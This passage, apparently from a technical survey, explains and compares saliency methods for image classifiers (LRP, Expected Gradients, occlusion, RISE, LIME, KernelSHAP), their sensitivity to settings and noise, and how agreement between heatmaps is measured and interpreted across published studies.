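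The alternative baselines are not neutral either. A blurred baseline gives credit to edges and fine texture but little to the inside of a large, even area. A mean baseline gives little or no credit to mid-grey pixels, just as a black baseline does with black pixels. It is also easy to choose a mean baseline by accident, because many pipelines subtract the average colour before the image enters the network, which makes an array of zeros represent that colour instead of black.

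Expected Gradients, also called GradientSHAP, draws its baselines from the training images:

EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))

Each sample uses a random training image as x′ and a random α between 0 and 1. With enough samples, the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the training images. The map resembles one from Integrated Gradients, but no single colour automatically gets a score of zero, because a pixel rarely matches all the baselines. With few samples, traces of the individual baseline images may show in the map.

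In the linear ball detector, averaging the scores from sampled baselines gives the same result as using the mean baseline, but in a network that saturates the results can differ. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, baselines of 0 and 2 give scores of 1 and 0, which average ½, while the mean baseline of 1 gives 0. The scores also depend on which images are in the baseline pool. If many of them show boats, a boat gets less credit for the "boat" logit.

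### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and hands it back layer by layer. A neuron j that holds relevance Rⱼ divides it among the neurons that feed it, according to their contributions zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ (activation times weight). Its versions differ in how they treat contributions of opposite sign. Two common rules are

LRP-ε: Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

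LRP-αβ: Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α × zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ − β × zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) × Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

Here zⱼ is the neuron's total input including its bias, and the plus and minus signs pick out the sizes of the positive and negative parts. A third rule, LRP-γ, first multiplies the positive contributions by 1 + γ. Suppose a neuron has relevance 4, no bias, and contributions of 4, 2 and −2:

| Rule | Input contributing 4 | Input contributing 2 | Input contributing −2 | Sum |
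|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε, ε = 0 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 | 3.2 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 2 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 4 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | 2⅔ | 1⅓ | 0 | 4 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 5⅓ | 2⅔ | −4 | 4 |

All but one of the rules pass on the full relevance of 4, but some score the third input as very important and others as irrelevant. A positive ε absorbs part of the relevance, especially from neurons whose total input is weak. Biases absorb some as well, so the pixel scores may not add up to the whole logit.

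The look of an LRP map depends on the rule. Sarpong and Commey list the known result that LRP-ε with ε = 0 matches Input×Gradient in ReLU networks without biases, so its map is just as grainy. Rules that favour positive contributions usually give smoother maps. In *EVO-LRP*, Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025) tuned the α and β of each layer in VGG-16 for different goals. The maps tuned for faithfulness or stability showed broad regions, while those tuned for sparseness showed sharp red and blue outlines. Their faithfulness scores are harder to interpret, because they define the score as an absolute correlation, which cannot exceed 1, but report values of 1.46 and 2.24.

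Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores for two networks that always give the same output. For example, for x ≥ 0, a network can compute the saturating function as either 1 − ReLU(1 − x) or ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). At x = 2, LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 gives x a score of 0 in the first version, because the bias receives all the relevance, and 1 in the second. Integrated Gradients gives 1 for both. Whether this is a fault in LRP depends on the purpose, since someone studying the network's inner workings may want the map to reflect how the network is built.

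Vision transformers need extra rules, because attention and layer normalisation (which rescales each patch's numbers) break the conservation of relevance. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats the attention weights as fixed and sends relevance only through the values they mix. AttnLRP also sends relevance through the calculation of the weights. The patches can leave a grid pattern in the map. Averaging over 50 transformed copies of the image suppressed this pattern but increased the time per image from 0.17 to 8.66 seconds.

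### Signs and colours

All these methods produce three scores per pixel, one for each colour channel, which the software has to combine into one. If a pixel scores 3 for red, −3 for green and 0 for blue, summing gives 0 and the pixel disappears, while taking the largest absolute value gives 3 and the pixel may be among the brightest in the image. For gradients, the sum is the response to brightening all three channels equally, so it misses when a network responds to the difference between red and green. For Integrated Gradients and LRP, summing preserves the total, a property called completeness that is lost when taking absolute values.

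Absolute values also hide which pixels counted against the class, but the sign of a plain gradient is often of little use. Smilkov and colleagues note that the gradient is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one. They got clearer pictures from absolute values on ImageNet, while signed values made sense for handwritten digits, which are always white.

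The colour scale also affects how the map looks. A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest and can leave the map almost entirely black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap values at the 99th percentile.

### One method with two "best" settings

*Playing the Network Backward* tuned each method twice on 50 ImageNet images, once for localisation and once for faithfulness, and tested both settings on 565 others. The table gives two of the six measures. The first is the share of the map's total absolute value that falls on the object. The second is the average logit as the most important 20 per cent of pixels are replaced with a mean value; lower is better. Each cell gives the result for the localisation setting first.

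| Model | Method | Settings | Share on object | Average logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LRP-γ | γ = 2 / 0.1 | 0.644 / 0.614 | 6.64 / 6.40 |
| ViT-B/16 | LRP-ε | ε = 0.25 / 0.1 | 0.592 / 0.582 | 6.88 / 6.76 |
| ViT-B/16 | SmoothGrad | σ = 20% for both | 0.517 | 7.02 |
| VGG-16 | LRP-γ | γ = 0.25 / 0.1 | 0.601 / 0.615 | 10.07 / 7.89 |
| VGG-16 | LRP-ε | ε = 0.5 / 1 | 0.613 / 0.639 | 8.61 / 8.17 |
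| VGG-16 | SmoothGrad | σ = 10% for both | 0.533 | 9.24 |
| ResNet-50 | LRP-γ | γ = 2 / 0.5 | 0.711 / 0.700 | 4.53 / 4.43 |
| ResNet-50 | LRP-ε | ε = 0.5 / 2 | 0.603 / 0.637 | 5.14 / 4.91 |
| ResNet-50 | SmoothGrad | σ = 15% / 10% | 0.549 / 0.544 | 5.17 / 5.19 |

(On VGG-16, the two LRP-γ settings also differ in ε and in which layers use the γ rule.)

For LRP, the settings chosen for faithfulness differed from those chosen for localisation on every model. Both LRP rules show the expected trade-off between the two on ViT-B/16, as does LRP-γ on ResNet-50, although the differences are small. On VGG-16, the faithfulness settings also put more of the map on the object than the localisation settings did. This may be because the localisation settings were chosen on a combination of three measures, using only 50 images.

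For SmoothGrad, the two settings hardly matter. They differed only on ResNet-50, where the localisation setting also scored slightly better on faithfulness. On a second dataset, Pascal VOC, the two settings for ViT-B/16 were noise levels of 10 and 15 per cent, with shares of 0.344 and 0.347. Integrated Gradients also had two different "best" settings on ResNet-50, 100 and 50 steps, though both approximate the same integral. Some of these choices are therefore probably due to chance.

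The trade-off is much clearer for the paper's own variant of LRP-αβ, which has a "temperature" that controls how narrowly relevance concentrates on the strongest paths through the network. On ViT-B/16, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7 with everything else fixed cut the share of relevance on the object from 0.711 to 0.556. But the average logit as the highest-ranked pixels were removed also fell, from 7.48 to 6.97, which is an improvement. The sharper map at 0.4 would look more convincing to most people, but it did worse on this removal test.

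## Methods that cover or mask parts of the image

Occlusion, RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP need only the network's output on altered copies of the image, whereas Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and LRP need access to its internals, such as gradients or activations. The first group therefore works on models behind a web service, models without gradients, and both CNNs and vision transformers. The drawback is that these methods depend on how the model responds to partly masked images, which its training data probably never contained. Below, f is the output for the target class, usually a probability in these papers.

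### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a CNN located the object in a photograph or just used the surroundings. They slid a grey square over the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the network predicted "tennis ball" if a ball in the photograph was still visible.

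Each location's score is the removal effect of the square centred there:

Oᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x with the square at i filled in)

The square that covers part of the image is usually grey or black. On a square image d pixels wide, a covering square p pixels wide that moves s pixels at a time has ⌊(d − p)/s⌋ + 1 positions in each direction. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used a 64-pixel square and a step of 8 pixels on images of 224 by 224 pixels, which takes 21 × 21 = 441 runs of the classifier. A 29-pixel square with a step of 3 pixels takes 4,356 runs.

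A negative score means that covering the region raised the class score, perhaps because the region contained evidence for another class. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide on one photograph and chose 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one, judging by the map's appearance rather than by what the network used.

### RISE

RISE hides many places at once. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it works like this:

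1. Fill a 7 by 7 grid with ones and zeros, each with probability ½.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels and cut out a random 224 by 224 piece. This is the mask M.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, which dims the hidden areas to zero, and run the model.
4. Repeat with N masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.
5. Average the masks, weighting each by the model's output: Rᵢ = Σₙ f(x · Mₙ) Mₙ(i) / (N × E[M]), where E[M] is the average mask value.

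The coarse grid keeps the number of possible masks manageable. It also avoids pixel-sized noise, which can change a network's output unpredictably.

If the masks contained only ones and zeros, Rᵢ would be the average output over the masks that leave pixel i visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) explains. An irrelevant pixel therefore scores the average output over all masks, not zero, so a pixel's score is informative only relative to the other scores in the same RISE map.

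The average also depends on how much of the image the masks leave visible. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) ran RISE with 6,000 masks from a 6 by 6 grid in which each cell was visible with probability 0.1. These masks leave about a tenth of the image visible on average, compared with half in the original RISE, so two maps labelled "RISE" may have been produced under quite different conditions.

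### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, approximate the model around one image with a linear model whose inputs are regions of the image:

1. Divide the image into M superpixels, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make N copies of the image, each with a random set of superpixels greyed out. Record zₖ = 1 if superpixel k is visible and 0 if it is hidden.
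3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between them and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit g(z) = φ₀ + Σₖ φₖzₖ by minimising Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over the copies.
6. Give every pixel in superpixel k the score φₖ.

Ribeiro and colleagues also limit how many superpixels the fit uses, and their example maps show ten. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) uses the common defaults of 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies.

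LIME can only find effects that belong to particular regions of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no set of visible and hidden superpixels can explain. LIME's linear model may also fit poorly even when the evidence is in one place. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) applied LIME to a ResNet-50 that classified scanned documents. With SLIC, a common superpixel algorithm, the linear model accounted for only 22 per cent of the variance in the network's output (R² = 0.22). The best of the paper's nine ways of dividing the page reached 57 per cent. The heatmap looks equally definite whether the fit is good or poor, so a LIME map should be reported with its R².

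### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

The Shapley value, which the example with x₁ × x₂ introduced, averages what a feature adds over all the orders in which the features could arrive. If F is the set of features and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are visible, then

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, for example, this fraction is ⅓ when S is empty, ⅙ for each S that contains one feature, and ⅓ when S contains both features other than i.

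Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, prove that Shapley values are the only scores that meet three conditions. First, the scores and a constant φ₀ must add up to the model's output. Second, a feature missing from the input must score zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall. LIME does not meet all three in general.

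The exact formula needs the output for every subset, and 50 superpixels have about 10¹⁵ of them. KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets. It fits the same kind of linear model as LIME, but weights a copy with m of its M regions visible by

π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, m) × m × (M − m)]

where C(M, m) is the number of ways to choose m regions from M. With four regions, the weights for one, two and three visible regions are ¼, ⅛ and ¼. A nearly empty copy therefore counts as much as a nearly complete one, whereas LIME favours the nearly complete one. For the fully hidden and fully visible images the weight is infinite, which forces the fit to match the model exactly on both. If the fit includes every subset, the result is the exact Shapley values.

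The values still depend on how v(S) is defined. Lundberg and Lee define it as the average output given the visible features, but computing that average requires knowing how the hidden pixels depend on the visible ones. KernelSHAP instead fills in hidden features as if they were independent of the visible ones. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent, and neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent on each other.

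The more realistic definition can give a nonzero score to a feature the model ignores. Suppose the model is f = x₁, and in the data x₂ always equals x₁, with an average of 0. At (1, 1), independent filling gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. With realistic filling, knowing that x₂ = 1 implies that x₁ = 1, so v({2}) = 1 and each feature scores ½.

### One function, several correct answers

The function f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1), with the baseline and fill value both set to 0, is a test case for comparing families of methods. Either feature alone is enough to give an output of 1, just as one boat is enough for a classifier when a photograph contains two.

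| Method | x₁ | x₂ | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | Effect of a tiny change |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | 0 | 0 | Loss when only this feature disappears |
| Integrated Gradients | ½ | ½ | Share of the rise along the path from (0, 0) |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | Average addition over both orders |
| LIME, equal weights | ½ | ½ | Slope of the best linear fit |
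| RISE, half the features visible | 1 | 1 | Average output when this feature is visible |

The gradient is zero because the function is saturated at this point. Removing one feature leaves the other, so the output stays at 1. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises until the halfway point and then stays flat, so Integrated Gradients gives each feature an average slope of ½. In the Shapley value calculation, the first feature added raises the output by 1 and the second doesn't change it.

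Both values are correct, but the 0 from occlusion is for predicting whether cropping out one boat would change the label, while the ½ is for dividing the credit.

LIME's scores fall in between and depend on its weights. Only the copy with both features hidden has a different output, so the less weight this copy gets, the smaller both slopes become. With the weights that Telnoff and colleagues use, each feature scores 0.35, and with very narrow weights both scores approach 0. RISE's scores of 1 should also be compared with the score of a feature that the function ignores. That feature would score 0.75, since three of the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ give an output of 1. If each feature were visible with probability 0.1 instead of ½, the ignored feature would score 0.19.

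### Images unlike the training data

Hiding part of an image may lower the classifier's score because evidence is missing or because of what fills the hidden area. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier might label an oval piece of photograph on a plain canvas as a balloon. The outline of a grey patch can also add evidence that wasn't in the original image.

LIME's copies are further from the original image than the word "local" suggests. Telnoff and colleagues hide each region with a probability of one half, so nearly all copies are missing roughly half the image. With 50 regions, only about two copies in a billion would have five or fewer hidden. Giving more weight to the nearest copies cannot help much when almost none are close to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a different scheme that first picks the number of visible regions at random, so some copies are nearly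 complete.

One remedy is to fill the gaps with generated content, as *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* does in a LIME variant called LIME-G. The copies look more natural, but a generator given half a boat may well draw the other half, and then hiding that half barely changes the score. This is the f = x₁ problem in the other direction, because visible pixels can stand in for hidden ones.

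Realistic fills do not necessarily make the maps more repeatable. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran each method ten times on 100 images, keeping the superpixels fixed and changing only the random copies. It used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how closely the runs agreed on the ranking of the top ten superpixels. Standard LIME scored 0.889, LIME-G 0.723, and another variant with generated fills 0.852.

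### What happens when only a setting changes

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, kept the method fixed and varied one setting at a time. They used GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and "robust" versions of both that were trained to resist small adversarial changes to the pixels. They tested on 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four networks classified correctly.

They compared maps by the rank order of their pixels, by the directions of their edges, and by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical maps. The supplement to *SAM* gives these average SSIM values:

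| What changed | GoogLeNet | Robust GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: random seed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Occlusion: 29-pixel square against 5, 17, 41 and 53 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Occlusion: 53-pixel square against 52 and 54 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| SmoothGrad: 50 noisy copies against 100 to 800 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Meaningful Perturbation: random seed | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

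(Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest blurred area that removes the class score.)

The first row is the most troubling because a random seed has no meaning. Weighting the copies by closeness doesn't remove sampling noise, and can even increase it by making some copies count for less, although Ribeiro and colleagues cited this weighting as the reason LIME is "fairly robust to sampling noise." The edge measure gave LIME much higher agreement than SSIM did. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the superpixel outlines that all LIME maps share.

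Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in SmoothGrad maps beyond 50 noisy copies. Bansal and colleagues agree that the maps can look stable by eye, but the SmoothGrad row shows that individual pixel values still change.

The right square size for occlusion depends on the object, so no single default suits every photograph. Bansal and colleagues tested tennis balls 19 and 84 pixels wide on a black background. For the large ball, squares of up to 29 pixels gave a blank map, because the part left visible was enough for the network to recognize the ball. For the small ball, the highlighted area grew with the square and became larger than the ball itself. Square size also matters in the two-feature example, where a square gives 0 if it covers only one feature and 1 if it covers both.

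Meaningful Perturbation's maps also depend on how strongly it blurs the image. As the blur radius rose from 5 to 30, the maps became more scattered for the ordinary ResNet and smoother for the robust one. On the image that Bansal and colleagues picked for its large contrast, the SSIM was 0.27 for the ordinary network and 0.85 for the robust one.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that robust classifiers have more stable maps, but their results clearly support this for SmoothGrad and Meaningful Perturbation, not for the methods that hide whole regions. When the occlusion square changed a lot, the robust ResNet's maps were less stable than the ordinary one's. For LIME, the robust networks' advantage did not hold across all three measures. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these networks tolerate noise in pixels but not missing patches. Robust training is a poor way to fix an unstable heatmap,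 since it produces a different model, and here it cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76 to 56 per cent.

More stable maps are not necessarily more faithful. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of noisy copies of the image that SmoothGrad averages over, its maps for the ordinary ResNet became more like the plain gradient maps of the robust ResNet, even though the two networks are quite different.

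Averages over a dataset can hide random variation in individual maps. When Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE three times on one benchmark, the share of maps whose peak fell on the object varied by only about half a percentage point around 89 per cent, but they also show individual maps with visible noise. *SAM* evaluated LIME with a test that restores important pixels. Changing the number of superpixels moved the average result 130 times as much as changing the random seed did. The seed also changed individual maps, but those changes mostly cancelled out across images.

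### The noise level within one method

Later work explains much of LIME's instability. Telnoff and colleagues repeated LIME with fresh random copies and measured the rank correlation between the scores of the regions, where 1 means the same order every time:

| How they divided the page | Correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 |
| Boxes around blocks of text | 0.93 |
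| 4 by 4 grid | 0.98 |
| Text boxes plus a 30 by 10 grid | 0.62 |

Quickshift, the least stable of these, is LIME's default, according to *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019). Agreement rose with the number of copies and fell with the number of regions, as one would expect from a regression, since more regions mean more weights to estimate from the same data. Much of the noise therefore comes from using too few copies.

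A coarse grid makes LIME repeatable but can't isolate small details. Many documents in this dataset contain identification codes that reveal their class. LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents, but with SLIC the code was in the top five in only 5 of those 15. Telnoff and colleagues think SLIC merged the codes with their surroundings. That is plausible, but they selected the 15 documents by the text-box result, and SLIC's poor linear fit could also have distorted the ranking.

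Noise of this kind limits how well LIME can agree with any other method. If each run is a stable map plus independent noise, and two runs correlate at r, then even a noiseless method that matched the stable map perfectly would correlate with a single run at only about √r. For Quickshift that is √0.43, or about 0.66. A correlation of 0.6 between Grad-CAM and one LIME run would then look like disagreement between methods when most of the shortfall was LIME's own noise. Averaging ten such runs would raise the expected correlation between two averages to about 0.88. (These formulas are only approximate for rank correlations.)

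Five runs may be slightly too few to estimate this noise. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) tested LIME and SHAP on tabular data rather than images. It found that its stability measure changed little with the number of runs, apart from a mild distortion on one dataset when only five runs were used.

Averaging doesn't remove the effect of a setting such as the size of the square, because each value defines a different measurement. Methods without randomness, such as occlusion, give exactly the same map each time they are run with the same settings, so their variation should be measured by how much the map changes across reasonable settings. With either kind of method, a difference between two methods is evidence about the methods only if it is clearly larger than the variation within each one, on the same images and under the same measure.

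## How far the maps differ, and what agreement shows

For a 224-by-224-pixel photograph and a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM computes 49 values, none of them negative. LIME computes about 50, one for each superpixel, and Integrated Gradients computes 150,528, which can be positive or negative. How much these maps appear to disagree depends partly on the method used to convert them to a common format.

### Putting the maps in a common format

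Both maps should explain the same output, logit or probability, for the same class and the same crop of the image. The resolution of the comparison also matters. Enlarging the coarse map and comparing it with the fine one pixel by pixel counts the fine map's pixel-to-pixel variation as disagreement. Suppose a pixel map consists of the coarse map's pattern plus independent noise at each pixel, with 99 times the pattern's variance. Pixel by pixel, the two maps correlate at only 0.1. Averaging over squares of 32 by 32 pixels divides the noise variance by 1,024 and raises the correlation to about 0.95. In real maps, neighbouring pixels share some of their noise, so averaging helps less.

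Comparing maps on the coarser layout is usually fairer, using the sum of the pixel scores in each grid cell or superpixel. Summing suits methods that divide credit among pixels, because LIME's score for a superpixel also describes the whole region. Averaging gives the importance per pixel instead, which can reverse the ranking when regions differ in size. For example, a region of 1,000 pixels that score 0.01 each ranks above a region of 100 pixels that score 0.05 each by total (10 against 5), but below it by average.

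To compare a signed map with Grad-CAM, one can either use the Grad-CAM values from before step 5 or set the signed map's negative values to zero. With the second option, one should add up the pixel values in each region before setting any negative totals to zero. Otherwise, a region where half the pixels score 3 and the other half −3 would look important, even though its total is zero. A plain gradient map that shows only magnitudes has no sign to compare.

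### Measures of agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists at three US companies what they would call a disagreement between two explanations. All but one said that the raw values from different methods are not directly comparable. They looked instead at which features came out on top (21 of them), whether those features counted for or against the prediction (19), and in what order they came (18). The common measures of agreement also ignore the scale of the scores:

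- **Spearman correlation** replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks. For n regions without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a region's two ranks. It is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order.
- **Top-k overlap** is the share of one map's k highest regions that are also among the other map's k highest.
- **Intersection over union (IoU)** turns each map into a mask of its highest-scoring area, then divides the area common to both masks by the area that either covers.

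For example, one method might score an image's five regions (5, 4, 3, 2, 1) and another (4, 5, 1, 2, 3). The ranks differ by 1, 1, 2, 0 and 2, so Σd² is 10 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. Both maps rank the first two regions highest, but one ranks the third region next and the other ranks the fifth. Their top-three masks therefore share two regions and together cover four.

| Measure | Agreement |
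|---|---|
| Top-two overlap | 1 |
| Top-three overlap | 0.67 |
| Pairs of regions in the same order | 0.6 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.5 |
| Top-three IoU | 0.5 |
| Top-three regions with exactly the same rank | 0 |

Agreement between these two maps is anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the measure. The exact-rank measure, one of six that Krishna and colleagues define, counts only exact matches in rank. They also tried a less strict version, which gives 0.44 for these maps.

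Ties and signs can also affect the result. After step 5, most cells in a Grad-CAM map may be zero, and if k is larger than the number of positive cells, the software fills the remaining top-k places with arbitrary zero cells. Krishna and colleagues pick the top features by magnitude, so these can include a region that counts strongly against the class, which Grad-CAM could never highlight.

### How much agreement chance produces

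Two masks that each cover a share p of the image at random have p² of it in common and together cover 2p − p². Their IoU is therefore about p/(2 − p):

| Share of the image covered | IoU expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.60 |

An IoU of 0.4 is well above chance for masks that cover 5 per cent of the image, but close to chance for masks that cover half of it. The chance level is ½ for the share of pairs in the same order, 0 for the Spearman correlation, and p for top-k overlap, where p is the fraction of the image in the top k.

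The formula suits masks of scattered pixels. Compact blobs either coincide or miss each other, which can raise the average chance IoU to as much as p. Photographers also tend to put the subject in the middle, and a blob there will overlap most other maps. A stricter control compares one method's map of a photograph with the other method's map of a different photograph. This keeps the usual shapes and positions and removes only what is specific to the image.

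Keeping the top 25 per cent of pixels fixes p, the share of the image that the mask covers. Keeping pixels above a fraction of the map's maximum, such as 0.2, lets p vary from map to map, which makes an IoU hard to interpret unless the study also reports p.

### What studies of images have found

Krishna and colleagues computed maps for 1,449 PASCAL VOC photographs with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. In their 2025 workshop paper, *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad used a ResNet-50 and described their sample only as "thousands of images". In *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026), Bitew, Almaw and colleagues ran a pilot on 2,847 small crops from 250 microscope images of blood.

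| Study | Methods | Spearman | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | LIME and KernelSHAP, by superpixel | 0.90 | |
| Krishna and colleagues | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, by pixel | 0.001 | |
| Somani and Prasad | Grad-CAM and LIME | | Often below 0.4 |
| Bitew and colleagues | Grad-CAM and LIME | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Bitew and colleagues | Grad-CAM and SHAP | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Bitew and colleagues | LIME and SHAP | 0.48 | 0.54 |

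At least three things differ between the rows with correlations of 0.90 and 0.001, so the gap may not be due to the methods alone. First, LIME and KernelSHAP are closely related, whereas SmoothGrad measures sensitivity and Integrated Gradients divides credit. Second, one comparison uses regions and the other uses single pixels. Third, Krishna and colleagues used the object outlines that come with PASCAL VOC as superpixels, so many images probably had only a background and one or two objects. With only two regions, the correlation is either 1 or −1, so an average of 0.90 would mean that the methods ranked the same region first in 95 per cent of images.

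Comparing the maps pixel by pixel probably accounts for much of the low agreement. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly on a small table of data about criminal defendants, but on photographs every pair of gradient methods, including closely related ones, had little or no correlation. The study did not add up the gradient maps within the same outlines, which would have shown how much of the disagreement remains at the level of regions.

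The agreement between LIME and "SHAP" also falls, from 0.90 in the first study to 0.48 in the malaria pilot, but the name "SHAP" covers different algorithms. Bitew and colleagues used DeepSHAP, not KernelSHAP. DeepSHAP works backwards through the network and scores pixels, so their two methods did not share a set of superpixels.

In the malaria pilot, the mean IoU over the three pairs was 0.58. Each mask covered the top 25 per cent of the crop, so an IoU of 0.58 means that two maps shared roughly 73 per cent of their highlighted pixels. This is clearly more agreement than randomly scattered pixels would give (an IoU of about 0.14), though part of the agreement may come from the cropping, which puts a parasite in the middle of most images. Part of the remaining disagreement may be LIME's own noise, since the pilot used only 100 altered copies and Quickshift superpixels, and did not repeat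 any runs.

Somani and Prasad's figure is the hardest to interpret, because they don't say how much of the image the masks in that comparison covered. If they covered half, an IoU just under 0.4 would be barely better than chance.

### When changing the method changes the conclusion

Disagreement between methods matters most when it changes what someone concludes about a model. For example, Elangovan and Ting found that InceptionV3 was the most stable network with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 was the most stable with Grad-CAM++, even though the two are closely related class activation mapping methods.

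The IoU in this study compares two stages of training, not two methods. Elangovan and Ting first trained only the final layer of each network to sort chest X-rays into five classes, then fine-tuned all the layers. They made a map of each X-ray before and after fine-tuning, kept the area above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 as a mask, and measured how much the two masks overlapped. They did this for the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. They also correlated the two maps directly.

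| Before against after fine-tuning | DenseNet201 | InceptionV3 | ResNet50V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM, IoU | 0.699 | 0.777 | 0.519 |
| Grad-CAM++, IoU | 0.690 | 0.643 | 0.383 |
| LayerCAM, correlation | 0.368 | 0.220 | 0.403 |
| Grad-CAM++, correlation | 0.345 | 0.386 | 0.506 |

The paper bases its argument on the two IoU rows. The correlations make the problem worse, because ResNet50V2 has the highest under both methods but ranks last on IoU. Under LayerCAM, InceptionV3 has the highest IoU and the lowest correlation. Very broad masks could produce that combination. Two random masks each covering 87 per cent of the image would also have an IoU of 0.777, and the paper does not report how much of the image its masks covered. Whether one network's explanations are more stable therefore depends on the measure as well as the method.

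The reversal is also less sweeping than the averages suggest. The averages weight rarer classes more heavily, so tuberculosis has 53 per cent of the weight with only 4 per cent of the test images. Without the weights, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019, which the paper calls negligible. The order of the models changes only for pneumonia. Under both methods, DenseNet201 is ahead for normal lungs and COVID-19, and InceptionV3 is ahead for tuberculosis and lung opacity. The overall reversal comes mostly from changes in the size of the gaps between the models, above all for COVID-19, where InceptionV3's IoU drops from 0.720 to 0.404.

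The large difference between the methods on InceptionV3 is a little odd, because the maps came from the layer that normally feeds the network's average pooling, where LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ should give nearly the same map. If the network kept its usual pooling, part of the difference may come from how the software computes Grad-CAM++.

Elangovan and Ting conclude that a claim about stability should either hold across several methods or be limited to one named method. Limiting the claim seems safer, because a result that holds for two class activation methods may still fail for Integrated Gradients or LIME.

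### How people choose between conflicting maps

Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 said they almost always use several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often encountered some form of disagreement between the explanations.

To see how people choose, the same team showed 25 participants five pairs of explanations each, drawn as bar charts. About half the participants came from universities and half from industry, and twelve had also taken part in the interviews. This study used tabular data, not images. A small neural network predicted whether a defendant had a high risk of reoffending from seven features, such as age and number of earlier crimes. For 68 per cent of the pairs, participants said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

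When participants saw any disagreement, they could pick one explanation or answer "it depends", and they chose "it depends" 38 per cent of the time. They picked KernelSHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, and Input×Gradient in 7 per cent of those that involved it. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent it was. Another third were that the explanation matched their intuition, and most of the rest were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

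None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model. Intuition is the riskiest, because it favours maps that hide a model's reliance on something unexpected. One participant noticed that Input×Gradient gave weight only to age and race, and suggested that this could indicate bias in the data. Someone who dismissed the explanation as implausible would have missed that possibility.

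Participants did much the same in their own work. Of the 14 who said they ran into such conflicts, half relied on personal rules of thumb, about a third had no clear way to decide, and only two mentioned measuring how faithful the explanations were.

### Does agreement show that a map is right?

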